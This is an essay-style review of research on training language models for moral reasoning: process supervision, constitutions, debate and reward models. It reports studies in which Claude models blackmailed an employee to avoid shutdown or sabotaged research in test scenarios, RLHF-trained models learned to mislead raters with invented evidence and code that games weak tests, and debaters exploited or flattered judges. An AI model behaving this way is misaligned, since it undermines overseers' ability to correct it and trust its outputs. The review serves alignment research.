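The developer could use the majority's verdict in place of a known correct answer. Suppose most people think Tom should tell Maya that her novel is weak, and a model's reasoning includes the false claim that Tom is a professional editor. Nearly every attempt to finish the reasoning from there would conclude that he should tell her, so the software would label the false claim an excellent step. If the model had admitted that Tom could be wrong about the book, more attempts would conclude that he should keep quiet, so this honest step would get a lower score.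 The developer would have 10 or 20 labels for each case instead of one, but all of them would come from the same verdict.

There is also no agreed test of whether a moral step is correct. Raters can disagree even about steps in grade-school mathematics. In one of DeepMind's comparisons, the share of correct answers judged to contain a wrong step was 22.8% if one rater's objection was enough, but 2.1% if both raters had to object. Raters would probably disagree more about a step such as "Maya's trust matters more than her feelings". *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that even when AI agents carry out practical tasks, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers have to estimate this from the outcome. In ethics, people may also disagree about whether the outcome was good.

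*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many open-ended tasks have several valid outcomes and no automatic check, so developers must rely on imperfect scores from reward models and judge models.

A further difficulty is that moral reasoning is structured differently from a proof. In a proof, each step usually depends on earlier ones, so one mistake can invalidate everything after it. People more often weigh moral considerations against each other, so if Tom gives one poor reason for telling Maya the truth, his other reasons may still justify telling her.

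Scoring methods designed for proofs can therefore penalize a moral argument for including more considerations. Suppose a reply to Tom mentions Maya's salary, her trust in him, the limits of his taste and the pain of bad news, and a reward model gives each point a 90% chance of being sound. Multiplying these probabilities gives the reply a score of 0.9^4, or about 66%. A reply that mentions only the salary would score 90%, so a model trained on these scores would learn to leave considerations out.

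Averaging the scores would remove this penalty, but the average would still not reflect how well a reply weighs the considerations against each other. A reply could list all four correctly and then conclude that sparing Maya a bad afternoon matters more than her income for the next five years. Each consideration would pass a separate check, but the advice would still be poor. A rater would have to judge the weighing itself, which is the part people disagree about most.

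Some parts of moral reasoning can be checked, as in mathematics or chess. A program or a careful person can check whether Maya plans to quit, whether her savings would last a year, and whether a quoted statistic is real. A program could also check whether the advice fits the importance the model gave each consideration, much as Kim and colleagues checked whether a chess move fitted the analysis. But the model could pass this test by choosing its advice first and then adjusting the importance of each consideration to match.

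Process supervision may still have one advantage in ethics. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that is rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction and learns to steer the user towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, a later change in the user's preferences cannot raise the reward for an earlier action. This removes an incentive for slow manipulation, but it doesn't prevent the assistant from being rewarded for an argument that fools the rater immediately.

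### Adding people's reasons to their preferences

If nobody can say for certain which steps are correct, a developer can at least ask people why they preferred one answer. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) use such reasons to write a constitution, a list of plain-language principles that a developer trains a model to follow. They call their method Grounded Constitutional AI.

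They give an example of how misleading a preference can be without its reason. A user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One model apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other explains that it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben", and politely asks for more context. People preferred the second reply, and the annotators' written reasons were about tone. They found the second reply more considerate and open, and the first "a little snarky". Without those reasons, a researcher might have concluded that people want detail, because the second reply is longer and more detailed.

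An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to infer the principles behind people's preferences. Bell and colleagues instead start from the written reasons in HelpSteer2, a public collection of preferences between pairs of answers. A language model rewrites the reasons as general principles. Software then groups similar principles, and a language model summarises each group.

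To choose among the principles, another model uses each one to predict which answer people preferred, and it can abstain when the principle is irrelevant. A principle's score is the number of correct predictions divided by 9 more than the number of relevant cases. A principle that is right in 90 of 100 relevant cases scores 90/109, or 0.83, while one that is right in 9 of 10 scores 9/19, or 0.47. Adding 9 prevents rarely relevant principles from scoring high because of a few lucky predictions.

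Annotators' reasons suggest the principles, but their preferences still determine which ones are kept. If they often prefer flattering answers, a principle favouring warmth could score well, and a sound principle that they often fail to apply would score badly.

The constitution combines the five best principles with five from PRISM, a survey that asked people how AI models should behave in general. Bell and colleagues added the PRISM principles because people comparing answers rarely mention dangers that don't come up in those answers.

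They then showed 51 people this constitution and one from the earlier method:

| Question | Preferred the new constitution | Preferred the earlier method's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |

The written reasons may not have caused most of this large difference. Participants could explain their choices, and all 70 explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution. Those themes are much more common in the PRISM survey than in the reasons from HelpSteer2. Fairness, for example, appears in 11.5% of the survey responses and 0.7% of the reasons. The experiment did not include a constitution based only on reasons, so it can't separate the reasons' effect from the survey's.

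Another 50 people judged the principles one at a time and had no clear preference for either set. Bell and colleagues conclude that the combination of principles matters. This result also fits the idea that people felt the lack of ethics in the earlier constitution only when they could compare it with one that included more.

Bell and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution. The two versions scored almost the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (62.4% with the new constitution and 62.1% with the earlier method's), and on a test of social bias (42.3% and 42.7%). But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the new version's answers and 37% of the other's. So the new constitution affected behaviour, but this comparison has the same problem, because principles about safety could have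 come from the survey.

### Reward models that also learn reasons

Two experiments outside ethics measure more cleanly what reasons add, because each adds them directly to a reward model. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. For 350 pairs of short clips, a person chose the better path and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". One reward model learned to predict only the choices, while another learned to predict the reasons too, which should lead it to use features such as the distance from an obstacle.

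The researchers also tried a mathematical rule that penalises very large rewards and sudden changes in reward. This rule requires no further human input. The robot's training combined the learned reward with an ordinary reward for the task, and the results below are for the larger of two weights on the learned reward:

| What the reward model learned from | Robot reached the goal safely | Annotators' preference score in blind comparisons |
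|---|---|---|
| Choices | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with the rule | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with the rule | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to the choices made people like the robot's paths much more, but the rule alone did at least as well. With the smaller weight, reasons and the rule together had the highest success rate, 78.3%, compared with 75.0% for the rule alone. The experiment had only three annotators and a few test scenes, so these differences could easily change in a larger one. Reasons evidently carry useful information, but a developer should try cheaper ways of improving a reward model before paying annotators to give reasons.

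In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) use people's reasons to change how strongly a preference counts. People watch pairs of clips from a driving game, choose the better one, and report whether either clip is unsafe. In an ordinary dataset, every clear preference has the same label, 1. With this method, a developer might keep the label at 1 when the rejected clip is unsafe and use 0.75 when the driver in the preferred clip only makes better progress.

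The label affects how far apart the reward model scores the two clips. With a label of 0.75, the training error is lowest when the model gives the preferred clip a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. With a label of 1, a wider gap always reduces the error, so the model learns to score dangerous driving far below slow driving. In tests with real users, these justifications could significantly improve safety, or the particular kind of safety a user had emphasised, but they sometimes reduced performance or another kind of safety.

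A developer could apply this to moral advice. If one rater prefers an answer because the alternative would deceive Maya, and another prefers it because it is better written, the first preference could get the larger label, so that polish influences the reward model less. But the developer would have to decide that deception matters more than style, and by how much. That is easy in this example, but weighing honesty against kindness is much harder. Both experiments also used short lists of reasons about things a person can see in a clip, and neither tested whether the reasons were good.

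### Advice, principles and the behaviour of Claude

*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), is the closest thing so far to a test of this idea on a language model's conduct. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model discovers that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can use blackmail to try to prevent the shutdown. In others, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

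The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaves well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. Selecting the training examples with the company's preference-based reward model worked even worse. The researchers think this is because the reward model was also poor at identifying good behaviour in these situations.

They then used examples in which the model not only behaves well but also discusses its values and the ethics of its choice. To produce these, they gave Claude extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and respect human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. They also tried examples in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice:

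| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens, or pieces of words) | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

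The second and third rows are the most useful comparison for this subject. Every example in both sets shows the model rejecting the unethical option, so a verdict on the model's conduct would be the same in both. The explanations seem to have made a large difference, but they may not account for all of it, because the extra instructions also introduced particular values, including deference to human decisions, that bear directly on the test.

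The advice examples did as well as the largest set of similar scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though they look much less like the test. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never chose blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. These results are consistent with the idea that reasons carry over to new cases better than examples of correct conduct, although Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways.

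The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. To make each example, Claude wrote a user's question and a reply, then rewrote the reply to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should act and why. When the researchers left out the rewrite, the examples still discussed ethical dilemmas, but the rate of unethical choices was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The experiment doesn't show whether the rewrites helped because they contained better reasoning or because they followed the constitution's conclusions more closely.

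Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. Training on the documents and stories together reduced the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Improvements from the documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

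These experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and other older models, and Anthropic's more recent view is less optimistic. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since training on explanations may generalize better than training on conduct alone and still fail in many situations.

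The reasons in these experiments also came mostly from the developer and its models. Anthropic wrote the constitution, and Claude wrote the dilemmas, the advice and the revisions. Nobody asked members of the public which reasons they accepted or recorded how a group of people changed their minds. The results therefore support training on good explanations when a developer already has a source of them, as Dargasz did with the hard-coded judge.

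A developer could test whether public deliberation can be that source by repeating the advice experiment with two sets of explanations for the same recommended actions. People would have accepted one set after a balanced discussion and the other after a quick reading. If models trained on the two sets behaved equally well in unfamiliar dilemmas, the extra effort of deliberation would be hard to justify.

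## Debates and other contests for human approval

Feedback on reasoning depends on someone spotting the bad steps. In a debate, an opponent looks for them, and the judge only has to decide who is right about the disputed step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge unaided.

### How a debate trains a model

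Two copies of a model receive the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which copy gave more true and useful information. The winner's reward equals the loser's penalty, and training over many debates makes winning moves more likely. A user who later asks the trained model a question gets only its opening answer, with no debate.

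In one example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of objections until they reach a point the judge can settle, rather than listing everything about both places. Each debater should expect the other to point out any serious flaw in their first answer, so the best strategy is to start with an answer that has none.

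The board game Go works in a similar way. A novice can't tell whether a master's move is good, but can watch two masters play on from it and count the score at the end. Alice wins a two-step debate if she has an answer that makes the judge side with her whatever Bob replies. In a longer debate, she must be able to answer each of his replies in a way that still lets her win, whatever he says next. Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only check simple steps could settle any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

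"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which two programs argued about which digit a hidden image showed. One had to tell the truth and the other had to lie. They took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge, which recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name its false answer in advance.

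### Why moral questions strain the main assumption

Debate rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater who claims that a picture of a cat shows a dog has to explain away the cat's green eye, then the shape of the eye, and so on until the claim is no longer believable.

The two sides in a moral debate may not need to lie. One debater says that Tom should tell Maya the truth about her novel because she is about to give up her salary. The other says that he should keep quiet because his taste in fiction is unreliable. If both reasons are true, neither debater has a false statement to expose, and they disagree about how much each reason should count.

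The rules also let a debater win by refuting a single point, which keeps debates short. That suits proofs better than moral arguments, which can often still hold when one reason fails. Irving and colleagues recognise the problem for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

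The judge may also start with a mistaken view and favour arguments that agree with it, as people did in the experiments described earlier. Irving and colleagues accept that someone could believe debate works for pictures of cats and dogs and still doubt that it would correct people's wrong moral sentiments.

### How much debates help human judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran the best-known early test of debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and some quotations, which software marked as genuine if they matched the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

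In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied AI debates about claims that people have strong opinions on. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge, for example, whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The AI debaters could cite reference sources.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They had no text hidden from the judges, so their only advantage was that they knew more. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, which explains why their first answers were often worse than guesses.

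| Experiment | Debaters' advantage | Correct judgments, debate | Correct judgments, one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Had read the story | 88% (60% unaided) | 78% (60% unaided) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Had reference sources | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Knew the subject better | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.3% before, 48.8% after |

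Debate helped in all three experiments, and it helped most when the debaters had read a story that the judges could not see. In the 2026 experiment, judges still did only slightly better than chance after a debate.

In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, a judge started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one. About half of these judges changed their minds. Judges with mainstream views switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with an adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

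Carro and colleagues also combined the votes of several people, giving more weight to more confident people. With this method, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When groups discussed a debate, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), so a developer who uses human judges might do better to pool private votes than to ask for a joint decision.

Human judges are expensive, and many developers would use a weaker model instead. Debate has had mixed results with such judges. In the 2026 experiment, it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports gains in three of five pairings of models on programming problems and abstract puzzles. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right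 answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's view instead of taking it on trust. In ethics, developers have no agreed way to tell whether the critic meets the first condition.

All of these questions have correct answers, even the ones that divide people politically. The experiments therefore support using debate to settle facts that bear on a moral question, such as how much Maya has saved. They don't show that debate would improve people's judgment of whether honesty matters more than her feelings.

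### When nobody argues the other side

Ordinary training on human approval resembles the single adviser more than the debate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects people's judgment when researchers do nothing to encourage deception. They trained a small model, which could already answer questions about long passages and justify its answers, to score well with a reward model. One version of the reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar answers, and another on general preferences between chatbot replies.

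People then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Their approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward model and 9.4 with the second, but the answers were barely more accurate. When the model was wrong, the share of people who accepted its answer rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. The trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions.

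The researchers found the same problem in programming. They rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people who check programs tend to write simple tests. Approval rose by 14.3 points with little improvement in correctness. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, and some were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and would presumably catch more errors with an hour. The models were also small and are now old. But paid raters usually work quickly too, and someone rating a moral argument can't look up the answer in a passage.

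Political persuasion involves a similar trade-off. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training models to persuade increased their effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive worked largely by getting them to supply more information, and also tended to make their claims less accurate. Rewarding a model for changing minds could therefore teach it to give Tom a long list of claims about publishing, some of them false.

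### Whether an opponent prevents this

Optimising for persuasion can have a different effect when the persuader has an opponent. Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of an argument and used the one that another model expected the judge to find most persuasive. AI judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the side with the correct answer gained more from the extra persuasiveness. This is probably the best evidence for the assumption behind debate, although the debaters had a text to quote and the researchers did not train them.

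In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained the debaters themselves. They rewarded a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash for solving mathematics problems to the satisfaction of a weaker judge model. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

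Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because in ethics a developer would have no accuracy figure to use in deciding when to stop training.

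This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every debate, whether or not the solution was correct, because the judge favoured longer ones. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them, and they describe a similar experiment by Wells and others in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A word limit counters one known weakness of the judge but also makes subtle objections harder to explain.

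### Arguments too tangled to refute

Suppose one debater wants Tom to keep quiet and presents a forecast that Maya will earn more as a novelist than she does now, based on 200 assumptions about sales, advances and film rights. The other debater is sure the forecast is wrong, since few first novels earn a living, but can't tell which assumptions are faulty, so the judge sees a detailed argument that nobody has refuted.

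*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) traces the obfuscated arguments problem to work in 2020 by Barnes and Christiano, who had people debate physics questions. Debaters on the wrong side could build long, complicated chains of argument, and their honest opponents could not find a short rebuttal. Even the dishonest debater may not know where the mistake is.

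A simple precaution is to ask judges for probabilities, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did. A judge who gets lost can then report 50%, and neither side gains much. But this leaves the question unanswered, and it relies on judges to notice that they are lost.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the second debater the new job of estimating probabilities. The first debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the second estimates how likely each one is to be true. The first must then identify an estimate that is too low or too high. If neither side can find the flaw in a tangled argument, the second debater can assign low probabilities and win. However, some correct arguments also lose, because they fail if any of their parts becomes slightly less certain.

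The latest proposal, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. In its main example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of exposing her. Ten such checks would expose her about 95% of the time.

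Suppose Alice says instead that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. One bad paper would overturn her majority, and a random check would have only a 2% chance of finding it. The new rules let Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses. Li and colleagues prove that under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no set of rules can do substantially better on these problems without using more information about how people make judgments.

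Applying this to ethics would be difficult, because everyone has to agree at the start on how the smaller claims combine. A majority of the claims might be enough for scientific papers, but nobody would settle Tom's dilemma by counting considerations, since Maya's salary could outweigh five minor ones. The method allows other rules for combining claims, but in a moral dispute people often disagree about which rule is right. Many dilemmas are also finely balanced, so an honest argument about one would lose for being too sensitive to small changes. That might be acceptable if the model learned to say that the case is close.

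### Models debating everyday dilemmas

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, studied debates about questions like Tom's. They chose 1,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole on which commenters had disagreed strongly, and asked pairs of models who was to blame. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They told the models to change their verdict if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

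In one format, two models answered at the same time. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT changed its first verdict in 0.6% of dilemmas when paired with Gemini and 3.1% when paired with Claude. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%.

These percentages understate the difference because they include dilemmas on which the models agreed from the start and had nothing to revise. Claude and GPT initially disagreed on 33.9% of the dilemmas. In those cases, Claude changed its verdict about five times out of six, and GPT about one time in eleven.

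GPT may have had better arguments, but the second format, in which one model read the other's answer before giving its own verdict, makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. When GPT went second, it agreed with Claude in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered separately. When Claude went second, they agreed only 40% of the time. GPT hardly ever gave way after committing to a verdict, but it usually adopted a verdict it had read beforehand. In a statistical model of all the debates, seeing another model choose a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT's odds of choosing it by 8.7, and Claude's by only 1.05.

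A developer who collected these debates as deliberation traces would find much that looked like good reasoning. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often adopted values that GPT had raised, such as personal autonomy. But a model trained on the traces could learn to defer to whichever debater speaks first, or to whichever one keeps its verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once and used models that are now old, so the figures may not describe current ones. Running every debate in both speaking orders would still be worthwhile in any new collection, to check for the order effect.

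### What wins teach when nobody can check the answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, held debates on 145 moral and other contested questions. Developers can't check whether the winners of such debates tend to be right, as they can in mathematics. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, argued both sides of each question against one another. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which model defended it.

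The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's prior views had a large influence. But some questions may have had a stronger side, since the set included dilemmas with a fairly clear answer. The data can't separate the two explanations, and a developer with only a record of wins would have the same problem.

When the debaters took turns, the judge also usually favoured the model that spoke second, presumably because its opponent could not answer its last point. The researchers could remove this advantage by having both sides submit their arguments at the same time, but they could not remove the influence of the judge's opinions.

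Before some of the debates, the researchers described to the debating model a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own earlier answers, and asked which side it would rather defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched without the description. This complicates the original proposal, which lets debaters choose their answers so that neither has to lie. On a factual question, that freedom lets both debaters tell the truth, but on a moral question it lets both be sycophantic by telling the judge what the judge already thinks.

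The models were more persuasive when they defended views they had expressed earlier. This may be because sincere arguments have an advantage, or because the judge shared those views. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those *against* the model's earlier view as clearer and more relevant, even though those positions did worse in the debates.

A developer could reduce the reward for choosing the popular side by assigning sides at random and comparing each debater with others who defended the same side. Suppose that in 80% of debates, judges decide that Tom should tell Maya. A debater who wins 80% of the time when arguing for telling is average, while one who wins 30% of the time when arguing for silence has beaten that side's average of 20%. But the extra wins could come from a memorable phrase as easily as from a better reason.

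*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how training can turn an AI judge's slight preference into a fixed rule in the model that learns from it. For example, if a judge slightly favours candour in close cases, a model trained on its decisions might recommend candour in all of them. The paper also reports that a panel of judges keeps the doubts its members share.

Debates contain more information than the list of winners. They pair objections with replies, and many of the replies contain checkable claims. A developer could verify those claims first, then have people rate each objection separately for strength and relevance, as Cooper and colleagues do, without asking who won. If a debater wins by saying that Maya has a year's savings when she has enough for three months, that argument would count as a success in the record of wins, but a fact-checker who read the transcript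 would find the mistake.

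## Rewarding models for good moral argument

Debate uses an opponent to expose bad arguments, but a developer could instead have a judge compare several arguments about the same dilemma and then reward the best ones. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on the premise that a model that argues better will usually judge better. Their model learned to give firmer and steadier verdicts, but its moral judgment did not improve.

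### Dilemmas from four novels

If Tom can be honest with Maya and also spare her feelings, a model can score well by recommending that he do both, without deciding which matters more. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues therefore wanted dilemmas in which nobody could fulfil both duties. They had a larger model, Gemma-4 31B, look for them in *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. It found 185 and translated each dilemma's facts and two competing duties into formal logic.

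Z3, a program that solves logic problems, then checked each translation. A dilemma passed if its facts allowed a person to fulfill either duty but not both. For example, if a child is starving and a man has no legal way to get food, he can feed the child by stealing bread or he can obey the law, but he can't do both. Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.

The check is reliable only if the translation is accurate. The worked example that the researchers gave Gemma would fail the check, because its facts already include the theft of the bread, so the man can no longer obey the law. The logic also treats both duties as absolute, so it can't express the thought that a child's life outweighs the price of a loaf.

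The researchers paired each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory) to produce 780 prompts. In each prompt, they told the model to resolve the dilemma strictly through one framework and recommend a course of action.

### A tournament among eight answers

The researchers trained a small version of Gemma-4. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and then judged them against each other. It compared all 28 pairs in both orders, for 56 comparisons. The judging instructions covered all 15 dimensions of the Wachsmuth taxonomy, but only the model's overall preference affected the reward. If the model preferred a different answer when the order changed, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

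They then used the Rao-Kupper formula, which allows for ties, to turn the results into a strength for each answer. If answers A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, the probability that A wins is e^*a*/(e^*a* + νe^*b*). ν is greater than 1, and a larger ν makes ties more common. Suppose A has strength 1, B has strength 0, and ν is 1.5. A wins with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 1.5), or about 64%. B wins with probability 1/(1 + 1.5 × 2.72), or about 20%. The remaining 16% are ties.

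This formula alone would give infinite strength to an answer that won every comparison, so the researchers pulled all the strengths towards a neutral value. They also subtracted 0.3 for each standard deviation by which an answer was longer than the group's average. Finally, they subtracted the average reward of the other seven answers from each answer's reward. An answer with a reward of 0.9 in a group where the others averaged 0.2 got +0.7, and training made answers like it more likely.

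The model also wrote private reasoning before each answer. The researchers did not train on this text directly, because developers may want to read it for signs of trouble, and rewarding it could make it less trustworthy.

### How well the judge matched people

Nobody rated the arguments that the model wrote during training. Human ratings came in only as a check on the judge, for which the researchers used 15,000 pairs from IBM's collection of publicly rated arguments. They tested the small model before training and, for comparison, Gemma-4 31B:

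| | Small judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the same argument in both orders | 66.5% | 89.3% |
| Of those pairs, agreed with people | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Agreed when people's scores were close | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Agreed when people's scores were far apart | 93.3% | 95.0% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that their judge rates arguments like human annotators, which is true of the pairs on which it had a steady preference. Over all pairs, it steadily preferred the same argument as the annotators only about 52% of the time (0.665 × 0.785), compared with 72% for the larger judge.

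The third row may matter most for training, because eight answers from one model to the same prompt are probably similar in quality. A judge that agrees with people about obvious differences could therefore still base much of the reward on something else.

The judge and the writer were the same model, so training also changed the judge. Afterwards, the judge had no steady preference on 47.3% of the IBM pairs, up from 33.5%.

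### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

The researchers then gave the model three tests that it had not trained on. MoralChoice contains short scenarios with two options, and the researchers used 680 ambiguous ones to see whether the model's verdict changed when they swapped the order of the options. ELEPHANT contains 1,391 posts from people who want everyday advice. In MORABLES, the model chooses the moral of a fable from five options.

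| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator, whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The second row measures moral sycophancy. Suppose Tom writes that he praised Maya's novel to protect her feelings, and Maya writes that Tom lied to her about it. A sycophantic model tells Tom that he did nothing wrong and tells Maya that she is right to be angry. The model did this almost as often after training as before.

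The third row measures framing acceptance, which means accepting a user's questionable description of a situation without challenging it. Tom might ask, "How do I protect Maya from finding out what I think of her book?" A good adviser would question whether she needs protecting, given that she is about to give up her salary. A model that accepts the framing would suggest ways to keep the secret.

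The model scored its own answers for framing acceptance, so the researchers had the larger Gemma score them too. The larger Gemma found framing acceptance far more often, in 54.3% of answers before training and 58.6% after. The rate rose under both judges, but their rates were far apart, so only the direction of the change is reliable. The other three rows did not need a judge.

Steady verdicts are desirable because the order of two options should not affect the advice. But steadiness does not show that the advice is good, since a model that always recommended lying would also be steady. The trained model at least did not become steadier by ignoring moral conflict, because it recognised scenarios as ambiguous slightly more often than before (19.1% compared with 16.0%). It also hedged less, giving indirect advice in 6.2% of its answers to the ELEPHANT posts, down from 25.5%.

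De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that firmness and acceptance of the prompt's framing are connected. A model rewarded for reaching a verdict needs premises, and the easiest to use are those in the prompt. The reward did not penalise false premises. They have not tested whether the two increased together during training.

The prompts may also have contributed. Each one presented the facts and the two competing values as settled, and the logic check had removed dilemmas in which someone could avoid the choice. Questioning a description would therefore have done little to increase the model's reward. A developer could include some dilemmas with misleading descriptions and reward answers that point out what is misleading.

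### From "because" to "must"

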